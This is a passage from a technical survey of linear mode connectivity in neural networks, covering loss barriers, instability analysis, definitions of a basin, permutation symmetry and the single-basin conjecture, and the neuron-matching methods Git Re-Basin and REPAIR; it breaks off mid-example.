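Whether two networks count as connected also depends on the tolerance. Frankle and colleagues count them as connected if the error rises by less than 2 percentage points. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, accept an excess loss of up to ten times the two networks' average loss, so two networks with a loss of 0.0001 would count as connected even if the loss between them reached 0.0011.

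Some experimenters measure barriers using only accuracy. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) defines the barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the line, and reports it for 1,225 pairs of networks, each about 99% accurate. The values range from 0.18 to 0.89, so accuracy falls to 82% even for the best-connected pair. These networks kept their original neuron order. The paper used 21 points per line, compared with 30 for Frankle and colleagues and 51 in the grokking paper. Any of these grids could miss a spike narrower than the spacing between points.

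### Dips and the convexity gap

Performance can also improve along the line before it gets worse. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, matched the neurons of pairs of image classifiers 16 times wider than the standard version, then moved each network a tenth of the way toward its partner. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, then fell closer to the midpoint. Moving the same distance in a random direction did not improve accuracy.

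If the training loss has a similar shape, the barrier understates the rise in the middle. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at both ends and at the midpoint, but dips to 0.1 a quarter and three quarters of the way along. The barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.5, even though it rises by 0.4 between the first dip and the midpoint.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, therefore define the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line:

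CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max of B(P, Q) over all points P and Q on the segment from θ_A to θ_B

The convexity gap in the example is 0.4. A gap of zero means the loss is convex along the whole segment. Juneja and colleagues use the gap to sort text classifiers into clusters. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) deals with the same problem by measuring the barrier from the average of the local minima on the line instead of from its endpoints.

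### Why nearby networks have small barriers

A barrier needs room to rise and fall. Let D be the distance between A and B, and let g(α) be the loss a fraction α of the way along the line. Suppose that the loss is smooth and that its curvature along the line (its second derivative per unit of distance) is never below −M. Because α covers the whole distance D as it goes from 0 to 1, the second derivative of g is at least −MD². Adding (MD²/2)α² to g therefore gives a convex function, and a convex function never rises above the straight line between its end values:

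g(α) + (MD²/2)α² ≤ (1 − α)g(0) + α[g(1) + MD²/2]

Moving terms across gives

g(α) − [(1 − α)g(0) + αg(1)] ≤ (MD²/2) · α(1 − α)

The left side is the excess that defines the barrier. On the right, α(1 − α) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals ¼. Hence

B(θ_A, θ_B) ≤ MD²/8

If the loss is convex along the segment, M is zero and there is no barrier. Otherwise, halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter if M stays the same. The bound also limits the convexity gap, because every part of the segment is shorter than the whole.

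Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, give a toy loss that makes a convenient check. It has one weight and two solutions, at −1 and 1:

L(θ) = (θ − 1)²(θ + 1)²

Its second derivative, 12θ² − 4, has its minimum of −4 at θ = 0. With M = 4 and D = 2, the bound is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2. The true barrier is the loss at θ = 0, which is 1. The bound is too high because the curvature reaches −4 only at the midpoint and is positive near the ends. If the two solutions move to −½ and ½, M and D both fall to 1, so the bound is 0.125. The true barrier is then 0.0625.

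The bound explains small barriers, but it doesn't help measure them, because anyone who can compute the curvature everywhere on a segment can also compute the loss there. The bound also fails when the loss has sharp corners, as it can for ReLU networks, because a corner where the slope suddenly decreases acts like infinitely negative curvature.

Singh and colleagues estimate the barrier using only information at the two solutions. When the loss has the same upward curvature H along the line at both solutions, which are a distance D apart, their formula gives a barrier of roughly HD²/8 at the midpoint. They reason that the loss rises faster out of a steep valley than out of a shallow one. For the toy loss, H is 8 and the estimate is 4, four times the true barrier. For real classifiers, they report estimates of about the right size.

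Distance alone does not reliably predict the barrier between two networks, because curvature also varies. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that distances and barriers correlate strongly in some settings but not in general.

### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle and colleagues asked how early in training the random order of the data stops affecting which linearly connected region a network ends in. Their method, instability analysis, has four steps:

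1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, showing them the examples in different orders and with different random alterations, such as crops.
4. Measure the barrier on the straight line between the two results.

The two copies are often called siblings. If the barrier between them is below 2 percentage points of error, the network is stable at step k. The experimenters averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders.

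When k is zero, the siblings start from the same random weights, but the error along the line between them still rises to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet, the smallest, where it rises by less than one point. For the other networks, the barrier shrinks as k grows. The table shows when each one becomes stable, judged by test error. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

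| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | Start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

For the two ImageNet networks, barriers are slightly higher on the training images than on the test images. Measured on the training images, ResNet-50 therefore becomes stable later, and Inception-v3 does not become stable at any tested value of k. Inception-v3 siblings from epoch 28 are thus linearly connected on the test set but not on the training set.

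Siblings that separate late also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the smaller barriers. To test this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after the copying and trained the siblings for the full length. The barriers for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were indistinguishable from before. The remaining training time therefore does not explain the result, and the state of the network at step k matters.

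The same paper links stability to accuracy in pruned networks. The researchers trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their values at step k and trained again. With 16.8% of its weights left and reset to step 0, a ResNet-20 was 3.2 points less accurate than the full network, and its siblings had a high barrier between them. As they reset to later steps, the barrier disappeared and the pruned network recovered its accuracy at about the same point, around step 500. Among these heavily pruned networks, only the stable ones reached full accuracy.

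Kwok and colleagues removed the randomness from the procedure by slightly changing the weights of one copy, then training both copies on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training reliably produced a barrier by the end, but the same change made later did not. The early instability is therefore a property of training itself, and random data order is only one way to trigger it. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more gradually at the start. Pretrained networks were more stable by orders of magnitude. Large enough weight changes still produced barriers between networks that ordinary training noise could not separate.

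### Where the barriers between siblings come from

Singh and colleagues copied a ResNet-20 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15 and tracked the error on the line between each pair of siblings as they trained. Siblings copied at epoch 0 had a wide ridge between them throughout. Those copied after an epoch or two descended together at first, but a lower ridge appeared within 10 to 20 epochs, long before training ended, and persisted. For those copied at epoch 15, only a small bump remained.

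Their explanation compares the siblings to two hikers descending a mountain in fog. Hikers who separate near the summit may come down on opposite sides, while those who separate lower down reach the same valley. Consistent with this, the angle between siblings is larger when they separate earlier. The analogy describes when ridges appear in the loss, but not why they appear there.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann look instead at what siblings have in common. They define a flat ocean as a convex region of parameter space in which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay the same, exactly or within a small tolerance. Many of its directions come from ReLU neurons that respond to only some of the inputs. Changing such a neuron's incoming weights doesn't affect the outputs as long as its response to those inputs stays the same and it stays inactive on the rest. In digit classifiers with 25,418 weights,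 the oceans they constructed had about 4,100 dimensions on average. A network could typically move about 300 times as far along these directions as along random ones before its outputs changed noticeably.

Two networks in the same flat ocean are linearly connected, because the ocean contains the line between them. To see whether this explains the connections between siblings, Lanzillotta and Hofmann copied digit classifiers at various epochs and trained the copies to epoch 500 with different data orders. Most siblings counted as connected under the paper's lenient standard, whereas the barriers between independently trained networks were much higher. In convolutional networks, siblings copied at epoch 50 shared about 60% of their flat directions, counted layer by layer, and those copied at epoch 250 shared about 75%.

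But the shared directions account for only part of the step from one sibling to the other. Lanzillotta and Hofmann projected the step onto the first sibling's flat directions, then projected the result onto the second's. This left 33% of the step's length in fully connected networks and 44% in convolutional ones. A common flat region therefore can't fully explain why the loss stays low between siblings. Another possible reason is that most neurons stay on or off for the same inputs all along the line, much more so than between independent networks. These results are preliminary and come only from small networks that classify digits.

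On test images, the outputs varied more visibly along the line between siblings, even where loss and error stayed low. Predictions changed in much the same way along the curves of Garipov and colleagues.

### Four meanings of "basin"

Papers on this subject use "basin" in at least four senses:

- a connected component of the solution set, which contains every solution that one can reach from a given solution by a continuous path of solutions, however winding
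- a region joined by straight lines, meaning a group of solutions with no significant barrier between any two of them (Kwok and colleagues use "loss basin" in roughly this way)
- an approximately convex region, in which the loss of any weighted average of networks exceeds the weighted average of their losses by at most a small number ε (the definition of Juneja and colleagues)
- a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which training reaches a given solution

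The number of basins can depend on which of these senses is used. Suppose a loss function of two weights has a horseshoe-shaped valley, whose floor is three quarters of a circle of radius 1. The loss at each point is the squared distance to the floor, so it is zero on the floor itself. The floor is one connected component, so there is one basin in the first sense. But the straight line between two opposite points on the floor passes through the centre of the circle, where the loss is 1, so these two solutions are in different basins in the second sense.

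The second sense does not divide the floor into separate pieces. Take solutions A, B and C at 0, 50 and 100 degrees around the circle. The barrier is about 0.009 between A and B and between B and C, but about 0.13 between A and C. With a tolerance of 0.01, B shares a basin with A and another with C, but A and C do not share one. The barrier from A to C is larger than the other two added together, so a barrier is not a distance.

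In the fourth sense, the same valley has infinitely many basins. Noiseless gradient descent with very small steps moves from any starting point straight to the nearest part of the floor and stops there, so each solution between the two tips attracts only the starting points on one line across the valley. The instability experiments test a looser condition. Siblings end at different points, and the experiments check only whether error stays low along the straight line between them.

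The second and third senses differ when three networks are linearly connected in pairs but the loss rises in the middle of the triangle between them. Juneja and colleagues point out that good connections between pairs do not guarantee a convex region, and the loss rises at the centre of planes through three of their text classifiers. But Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, examined larger groups of siblings that had separated late enough for the centre of the region between them to perform better than the siblings themselves. About 300 copies of LeNet spanned a region with as many dimensions as that number of points allows, so the low loss at its centre is not the result of all the copies lying close to a single line or plane.

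Noise in training complicates the fourth sense. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, consider a valley whose floor has zero loss everywhere but whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Let y be the position along the floor and x the distance from it, and let the loss be

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

where g(y) is the steepness of the walls. On the floor itself, nothing pushes the network along the valley. But noise keeps knocking it up the walls, and there the loss also slopes along the valley, toward places where g is smaller. The average value of x² is T/g(y), where T is the strength of the noise, so the average push along the valley is proportional to −T · g′(y)/g(y). It drives the network toward the places with the gentlest walls and vanishes when there is no noise.

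Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect on low-loss paths between separately trained image classifiers. They found that curvature rises sharply away from the ends, even where the loss stays nearly flat. They then started networks partway along a path and trained them with stochastic gradient descent, returning them to the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted toward the nearer end, and did so faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, both of which make training noisier. In one case they drifted this way even though the loss was slightly higher at that end. Without the correction, they drifted off the path. The experiment therefore measures the push along the path but does not show that ordinary training would return to the same solution.

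The same team repeated the sibling experiment with ResNet-20. As k increased, the loss barrier between the siblings faded sooner than the rise in curvature between them. Two networks can therefore share a basin by the straight-line test while noise still tends to keep them apart.

Training noise may therefore make a network very unlikely to drift between an intended solution and a loophole solution, even if both lie in one connected component. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that rising curvature could keep networks that generalize well from drifting to overfitted solutions in this way, but they leave the idea for future work. The curvature around a loophole solution could also be lower than around the intended one, in which case the same push would favour the loophole.

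## Permutation symmetry and the single-basin conjecture

When two networks start from different random weights, they can learn the same feature in different neurons. A neuron that responds to fur might be number 3 in one network and number 40 in the other. Averaging the networks weight by weight then mixes unrelated neurons, and the average can perform badly even if both networks have learned the same features. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that this mismatch accounts for essentially the whole barrier between separately trained networks if the networks are wide enough.

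### Counting the copies

Suppose two neurons in the same hidden layer trade places, and each takes along its input weights, its added constant and its output weights. Every neuron in the next layer then adds up the same terms in a different order, so the network's output stays the same for every input. Reordering a whole layer works the same way. Let W hold the weights entering the layer, b its constants and V the weights leaving it. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The reordered network has

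W′ = PW, b′ = Pb, V′ = VPᵀ

The activation function acts on each neuron separately and Pᵀ undoes P, so the changes cancel.

A layer of m distinct neurons has m! orderings, and the total for a network is the product over its hidden layers. Hidden layers of three and four neurons give 3! × 4! = 144 equivalent copies of one network. Three layers of 512 neurons give about 10³⁵⁰⁰. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number for the image classifier ResNet-50 at about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹, compared with some 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Skip connections restrict the possible orderings because they add each neuron's output to that of the neuron with the same number in a later layer, so both layers must use the same order.

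If one copy is a solution, all of them are. Random initial weights have no preferred order, so training is equally likely to end at any of the copies. Even if two separate runs learn exactly the same neurons, they will almost never end with them in the same order.

### Two neurons that compute |x|

A network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and no added constants is enough to show how reordering creates a barrier. Its output is

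f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x)

A network with two hidden ReLU neurons, input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) computes |x|, because the first neuron passes on positive inputs and the second reverses the sign of negative ones. Swapping the neurons changes the input weights to (−1, 1), but the network still computes |x|.

On the straight line between the two, the network a fraction α of the way along has input weights (1 − 2α, 2α − 1), so its output is |1 − 2α|·|x|. If the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, and the right answer to both is 1, the average squared error is

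L(α) = (1 − |1 − 2α|)²

The error is 0 at both ends and reaches ¼ a quarter of the way along. Halfway, both input weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every input and the error is 1. The barrier between these two networks is therefore 1, although they compute the same function. If we swap the copy's neurons back before interpolating, the two networks coincide and the barrier disappears.

With only two neurons, no curve avoids the barrier either. Every path takes w₁ from 1 to −1, so w₁ is 0 somewhere along it. At that point the first neuron contributes nothing, and the second responds to at most one of the two examples. At least one example therefore gets an output of 0 and a squared error of 1, so the average loss is at least ½. A spare third neuron would allow a curve with zero loss, as in the example of Alice, Bob and Charlie.

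### What the conjecture claims

In the informal version of the conjecture, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent belong to a set whose members can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. The formal version says that there is a width h such that, for every network at least that wide, there are a set S of solutions and a rule Q that assigns a reordering to each solution in S, with

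B(P(θ₁, Q(θ₁)), θ₂) ≈ 0 for all θ₁ and θ₂ in S

and that stochastic gradient descent finds a solution in S with high probability. Here B is the barrier and P(θ, π) is the network θ after the reordering π.

Taken literally, the formula reorders only θ₁, which makes the condition too strong. In the |x| example, neither ordering of the network has a small barrier to both copies. The informal version avoids this problem by reordering both networks, which amounts to replacing θ₂ with P(θ₂, Q(θ₂)). It still requires a single ordering of each network to work with every partner, but most experiments match two networks at a time and so support only a pairwise claim, as *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out.

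Entezari and colleagues restrict the conjecture to solutions that stochastic gradient descent is likely to reach, because many others exist that ordinary training never finds. Whether the conjecture covers loophole solutions therefore depends on how often training reaches them. If nearly every training run ends at a loophole solution, or if loophole and intended solutions are both common, the conjecture implies that these common solutions lie in one basin, meaning a region joined by straight lines. But if only one run in a thousand finds a loophole solution, that solution can lie outside S and behind a high barrier without contradicting the conjecture.

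Entezari and colleagues also leave out the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, in which a neuron's input weights are multiplied by a positive factor and its output weights are divided by the same factor. They argue that training tends to produce balanced weights, so two trained networks are unlikely to differ much in scaling, while all orderings of the neurons are equally likely.

### The first evidence

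Trying every ordering is possible only for very small networks, so Entezari and colleagues tested the conjecture indirectly. They compared the barriers between separately trained networks with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single trained network. The copies satisfy the conjecture because undoing the reordering removes every barrier between them.

Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two kinds of barrier were very similar. In networks with one hidden layer, both rose with width and then fell, peaking at about the width at which the networks could just fit the training data. Adding layers quickly raised both. They remained similar after a search for better orderings by simulated annealing, a randomized method. The search removed the barrier between some pairs of shallow networks trained on handwritten digits, but found no useful reordering for deep networks.

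Ainsworth and colleagues object that this comparison does not test the conjecture directly. Even if no reordering could remove the barriers between separately trained networks, those barriers could be as high as the ones between reordered copies. The comparison is least informative for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, where the error halfway between networks was close to that of random guessing in both groups, because barriers near their maximum look alike whatever their causes.

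Entezari and colleagues also proved a limited version of the conjecture for untrained networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons and d inputs. If the weights of both networks are random draws from the same uniform distributions, then for any given input of a fixed length there is, with high probability, a reordering such that

| output of the averaged network − average of the two outputs | = Õ(h^(−1/(2d+4)))

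where Õ ignores logarithmic factors. The gap vanishes as h grows, but extremely slowly. Halving it takes roughly 2^(2d+4) times as many neurons, which is about 17 million times as many for a network with ten inputs. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784.

### Three ways to match neurons

*Git Re-Basin* replaced the random search with three algorithms that construct a reordering of network B to fit network A.

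The simplest, activation matching, pairs neurons that respond alike. Run both networks on the training data, and let zᵢᴬ and zᵢᴮ list one layer's responses to example i. The algorithm picks the permutation matrix P that minimizes

‖z₁ᴬ − Pz₁ᴮ‖² + … + ‖zₙᴬ − Pzₙᴮ‖²

Reordering a vector's entries doesn't change its length, so this is the same as maximizing the sum of the products zᵢᴬ · Pzᵢᴮ. The score for a pair of neurons, one from each network, is the product of their responses summed over the examples, and the task is to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is the linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly. In the |x| example, the neurons of A respond to the inputs 1 and −1 with (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of the swapped copy respond with (0, 1) and (1, 0). Pairing them in their existing order scores 0 and swapping them scores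 2, so the algorithm swaps them. The algorithm handles each layer separately.

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering that brings B as close as possible to A in parameter space, which is the same as maximizing the inner product of their weights. For networks with two hidden layers and weight matrices A₁, A₂, A₃ and B₁, B₂, B₃, it maximizes

⟨A₁, P₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₂, P₂B₂P₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨A₃, B₃P₂ᵀ⟩

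where ⟨X, Y⟩ multiplies corresponding entries of two matrices and adds up the results. Deeper networks add one more middle term for each layer. The middle terms make the problem hard, because each depends on the orders of two neighbouring layers at once. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that with two or more hidden layers the problem is NP-hard, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee to come within a constant factor of the best score (assuming, as usual, that P ≠ NP).

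They therefore settle for a good reordering instead of the best one. If P₂ stays fixed, the terms that contain P₁ combine into

⟨P₁, A₁B₁ᵀ + A₂ᵀP₂B₂⟩

which is again a linear assignment problem. The algorithm solves it for P₁, then solves the corresponding problem for P₂ with P₁ fixed, and keeps cycling through the layers until nothing changes. The score never falls and the number of reorderings is finite, so the process must stop, though perhaps at a reordering that is only locally best. It took 3 seconds for three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. Repeating the cycle matters a great deal. For ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the averaged network reached 51% accuracy after the full procedure but only about 7% after a single pass through the layers.

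The third algorithm searches for the reordering that gives the averaged network the lowest training loss. A reordering can't change by small amounts, so gradient descent does not apply directly. The algorithm works around this with a straight-through estimator:

1. Keep a freely adjustable list of weights θ̃, which starts as a copy of A.
2. Use weight matching to find the reordering of B that is closest to θ̃.
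3. Average that reordered network with A and compute the training loss of the average.
4. Compute the gradient as if step 2 had left θ̃ unchanged, use it to update θ̃, and return to step 2.

Because θ̃ starts at A, the first reordering is the one that weight matching finds, and later steps try to improve on it. This method gave the lowest barriers of the three but took by far the most computation. Its advantage was fairly small, even over weight matching, which is surprising because weight matching never uses the data or the loss.

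### How wide the networks had to be

On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. The average of the two networks even had a lower test loss than either network.

Ainsworth and colleagues then used weight matching on pairs of ResNet-20 classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10, and found the first zero-barrier line between ResNets trained from different random weights. These networks were 32 times wider than the standard ResNet-20, with 2,048 channels (the equivalent of neurons) in the last block instead of 64, and had about a thousand times as many weights. At the standard width, a clear barrier remained after matching, and it shrank steadily as the networks became wider. VGG-16 followed the same trend up to four times its standard width, the largest version that fit in memory.

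How well matching works also depends on training. Early in training, matching did not remove the barriers between fully connected networks, and they faded only as training went on. This doesn't contradict the theorem about random weights, which requires networks far wider than those in the experiment. But it does suggest that small barriers depend on what the networks learn, not just on the vast number of orderings to choose from.

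For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, weight matching cut the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would do better, and they note that a failed search cannot refute the conjecture, because an untried reordering might still work. Successes are therefore more informative than failures, because they establish that a suitable reordering exists for particular pairs of networks. A remaining barrier could mean that the algorithm missed a good reordering, that the networks were too narrow, or that the conjecture is false.

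Ainsworth and colleagues also matched two networks trained on different splits of CIFAR-100, one mostly on images from the first 50 classes and the other mostly on images from the last 50. After matching, some of the averaged networks had a lower test loss on all 100 classes than either original, although their accuracy was no higher. Matching can thus join networks with somewhat different skills. But both networks were trained on some images from every class, and neither had to rely on a cue that the other did not use.

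### Variance collapse and REPAIR

These ResNets differed from standard ones in their normalization as well as their width. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) noticed from the published code that Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced batch normalization with layer normalization, which rescales the responses within a layer separately for each input. With batch normalization, matched ResNets still had high barriers, which Jordan and colleagues traced to a loss of variation inside the averaged network.

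Let X₁ and X₂ be the summed inputs of two matched neurons in the first layer, as they vary from one training example to the next. In the network halfway between, the same neuron receives (X₁ + X₂)/2. If X₁ and X₂ have the same variance and a correlation of c, the variance of their average is

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (½ + ½c) · Var(X₁)

Perfectly matched neurons have c = 1 and lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues found that the correlation between matched neurons is typically about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance. The calculation is exact only for the first layer. If every layer lost the same share, only 3% would remain after ten layers. In practice, the variance fell more than tenfold by the last layers of VGG and ResNet-50 networks, and almost to zero in a 35-layer fully connected network. When each neuron in the last layers gives almost the same response to every input, the network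 can no longer distinguish the inputs.

REPAIR rescales and shifts each neuron's summed input so that its mean and standard deviation match those of the original networks. For the network a fraction α of the way along the line, the targets are

mean(X_α) = (1 − α)·mean(X₁) + α·mean(X₂)

std(X_α) = (1 − α)·std(X₁) + α·std(X₂)

Jordan and colleagues insert temporary batch normalization layers with these targets, run about 5,000 training images through the network to measure the current values, and fold the resulting corrections into the weights. This leaves the architecture unchanged and requires no further training.

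The table shows test accuracy halfway along the line between two matched networks. The standard ResNet-18 classifiers at the ends of the line have 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Dataset | Matching only | Matching and REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, batch normalization | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, layer normalization | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
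| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

Layer normalization restores part of the lost variance because it rescales the responses at every layer while the network is running, which stops the loss of variance from building up. After training, batch normalization uses fixed averages that no longer fit the averaged network. This difference explains why an earlier method based on optimal transport left a barrier of 16 percentage points between standard ResNet-18s, while *Git Re-Basin* reported none between its wide ResNets.

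REPAIR also reduces the accuracy that averaged networks lose as depth increases. In fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, a simpler version of the correction kept averages of matched networks above 90% accuracy for up to 27 layers, compared with 6 layers without it. On ImageNet, a barrier of 20 points remained for ResNet-50 and 13 points for the version twice as wide.

Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that these results are qualified evidence for the conjecture. The correction changes a repaired network's weights, so the network is no longer a weighted average of the two originals. The correction is zero at both ends of the line and grows in between, so the repaired networks form a curve through parameter space that passes near the line. The results for batch-normalized networks therefore show mode connectivity along an easily computed curve. Whether they also show linear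 mode connectivity depends on whether the stored averages of batch normalization count as weights. In a network with batch normalization after every convolution, applying REPAIR to the convolutions only recomputes those averages, as experimenters had already done for the curves of 2018.

### Why wide networks should match

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (Ferbach et al., 2023) explains the role of width by treating each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its weights. A layer is then a cloud of points, and reordering its neurons leaves the cloud unchanged. Matching two layers means pairing the points of their clouds so that the distances between paired points are as small as possible. This is a classic problem in optimal transport, which studies how to move one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

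If the neurons of networks A and B are independent draws from the same distribution, the two sets of neurons resemble each other more closely as the layers get wider. Each neuron in A then has a close counterpart in B, and averaging two nearly identical neurons changes little.

The main theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of N neurons whose output is the average of the neurons' contributions:

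f(x) = (1/N) · [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)]

Two such networks, A and B, start from independent random weights and train for the same time on the same kind of data, in small enough steps. For any tolerance, if N is large enough, then with high probability B's neurons can be reordered so that every network on the line from B to A outputs the weighted average of A's and B's outputs, to within that tolerance. With a squared loss, the barrier is then close to zero. The proof assumes a bounded activation function such as the sigmoid, which excludes ReLU, although the paper mentions a weaker condition. The proof works because the neurons of a very wide network influence one another only through the network's total output, so they remain nearly independent throughout training.

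In the same limit, both clouds evolve in the same way during training, so the two trained networks compute nearly the same function. The theorem therefore cannot show whether a reordering would connect an intended solution to a loophole solution, because separate runs in this limit do not produce different kinds of solution.

For deep networks, Ferbach and colleagues have to assume that the neurons in each layer are independent, which holds at random initialization but is unproven after training. The required widths also grow enormously with depth. Filling an n-dimensional region so that every location is within ε of a point takes on the order of (1/ε)ⁿ points, and n for each layer is set by the width needed in the previous layer. With five inputs and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first hidden layer needs 10⁵ neurons and the second needs 10 to the power of 100,000. A matching lower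 bound shows that this growth is unavoidable when the neurons' weights spread out in all directions.

Trained networks need far less width than that, so their neurons presumably do not spread out in all directions. If the weights lie close to a subspace of k dimensions, k largely replaces n in the exponent. Ferbach and colleagues checked this on networks with three layers of 512 neurons, trained on handwritten digits at various learning rates. Barriers were generally higher where the approximate dimension was higher, though the pattern was less clear at the highest learning rate and with the optimizer Adam. Low-dimensional weights would explain why small barriers appear only after some training, since random weights point in every direction and learning concentrates them on a few useful ones.

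### A barrier that falls, rises and falls again

A wider network doesn't always have a lower barrier after matching. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, worked out the effect of width in a model where they could describe every exact solution. A student network with m neurons learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network with M ReLU neurons, whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length. Each network's output is the sum of its neurons' responses, and the inputs cover a whole sphere.

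When the loss is zero, every active student neuron is a scaled-down copy of some teacher neuron, and the copies of each teacher neuron add up to the original. A solution thus divides the student neurons among the teacher neurons. Averaging two matched student neurons does no harm if they copy the same teacher neuron, since the copies still add up correctly. If they copy different teacher neurons, their average is a mixture that responds wrongly to some inputs.

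When the student has as many neurons as the teacher (m = M), it has one copy of each teacher neuron. Any two solutions are therefore reorderings of each other, and matching removes the barrier completely. Extra neurons make a perfect match less likely. With two teacher neurons and three student neurons, each student has two copies of one teacher neuron. If the same teacher neuron is duplicated in both students, all three neurons match. Otherwise, one is paired with a copy of the other teacher neuron.

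In very wide students, each teacher neuron has about m/M copies, give or take roughly the square root of that number, so the share of mismatched neurons shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Zhan and colleagues prove that the barrier falls at least this fast, whatever the number of inputs, which greatly improves on the rate of Entezari and colleagues. The barrier falls as m rises to M, climbs to a peak at m = 2M, and then falls toward zero, a pattern known as double descent. Zhan and colleagues report a similar trend on handwritten digits and in more complex networks.

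The analysis assumes that each extra neuron is equally likely to copy any teacher neuron, an assumption that Zhan and colleagues checked in simulations. It also covers only students that agree with the teacher on every input, which rules out loophole solutions. Some barriers still remain after the best possible matching, so a leftover barrier is not evidence that two networks have learned different functions.

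### Width without matching

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that the barriers between very wide networks are small even without reordering their neurons. The table gives the drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, halfway between two separately trained networks.

| Network | Times standard width | Dataset | Without matching | With weight matching |
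|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 16 | Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected | 16 | Pictures of clothing | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | 16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

In three of the four cases, the average drop in accuracy was larger with matching than without it, although the results varied considerably between pairs. Randomly shuffling the neurons also reduced accuracy only slightly. In networks this wide, a small drop after matching is therefore weak evidence that matching kept the drop small.

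The explanation differs from the one based on similar neurons. Training with a penalty on large weights leaves each network using only a few of the many directions available in a wide layer, and two networks are unlikely to use the same ones. The weights of A then barely react to signals from B, and vice versa, so both networks can operate inside the average without disturbing each other. Halving the weights halves the signal at every layer, so the output of layer ℓ in the halfway network is

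(½)^ℓ · (output of A + output of B)

At the last layer this is the average of the two networks' scores, shrunk by a large factor (512 with ten layers). As on the path that shrinks a network's weights to zero, accuracy stays high but the loss rises. Ito and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the scores by a suitable constant, which almost removed the loss barrier. Like REPAIR, this correction moves the network off the straight line, so the barrier on the line itself remains. When they weakened the penalty on large weights, so that each network used more directions, the networks were no longer connected.

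This mechanism, like the path through idle neurons, does not require the two networks to use the same features, so it could in principle connect an intended solution to a loophole solution. Ito and colleagues did not test such a pair.

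## Where neuron matching falls short and what other symmetries add

The single-basin conjecture covers only solutions that stochastic gradient descent is likely to find. Ainsworth and colleagues showed that this restriction is necessary by constructing two tiny networks that fit the same data perfectly but cannot be joined by a low-loss straight line, however their neurons are reordered.

### Two solutions that no reordering connects

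The task is to label points in a square whose coordinates x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1. A point is positive if x₁ is below 0 and x₂ is above 0, which is true of a quarter of the square. Each network has two hidden layers with two ReLU neurons each, so its neurons can be ordered in only 2! × 2! = 4 ways, and Ainsworth and colleagues checked them all. Roughly, each layer tests one of the two conditions.

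A pair with simple weights shows the problem. In network A, the first layer computes ReLU(x₁), which is above zero when the first condition fails, and passes x₂ along as ReLU(x₂ + 1). The second layer keeps the first result and computes ReLU(−x₂), which is above zero when the second condition fails. Network B tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second. Both networks output

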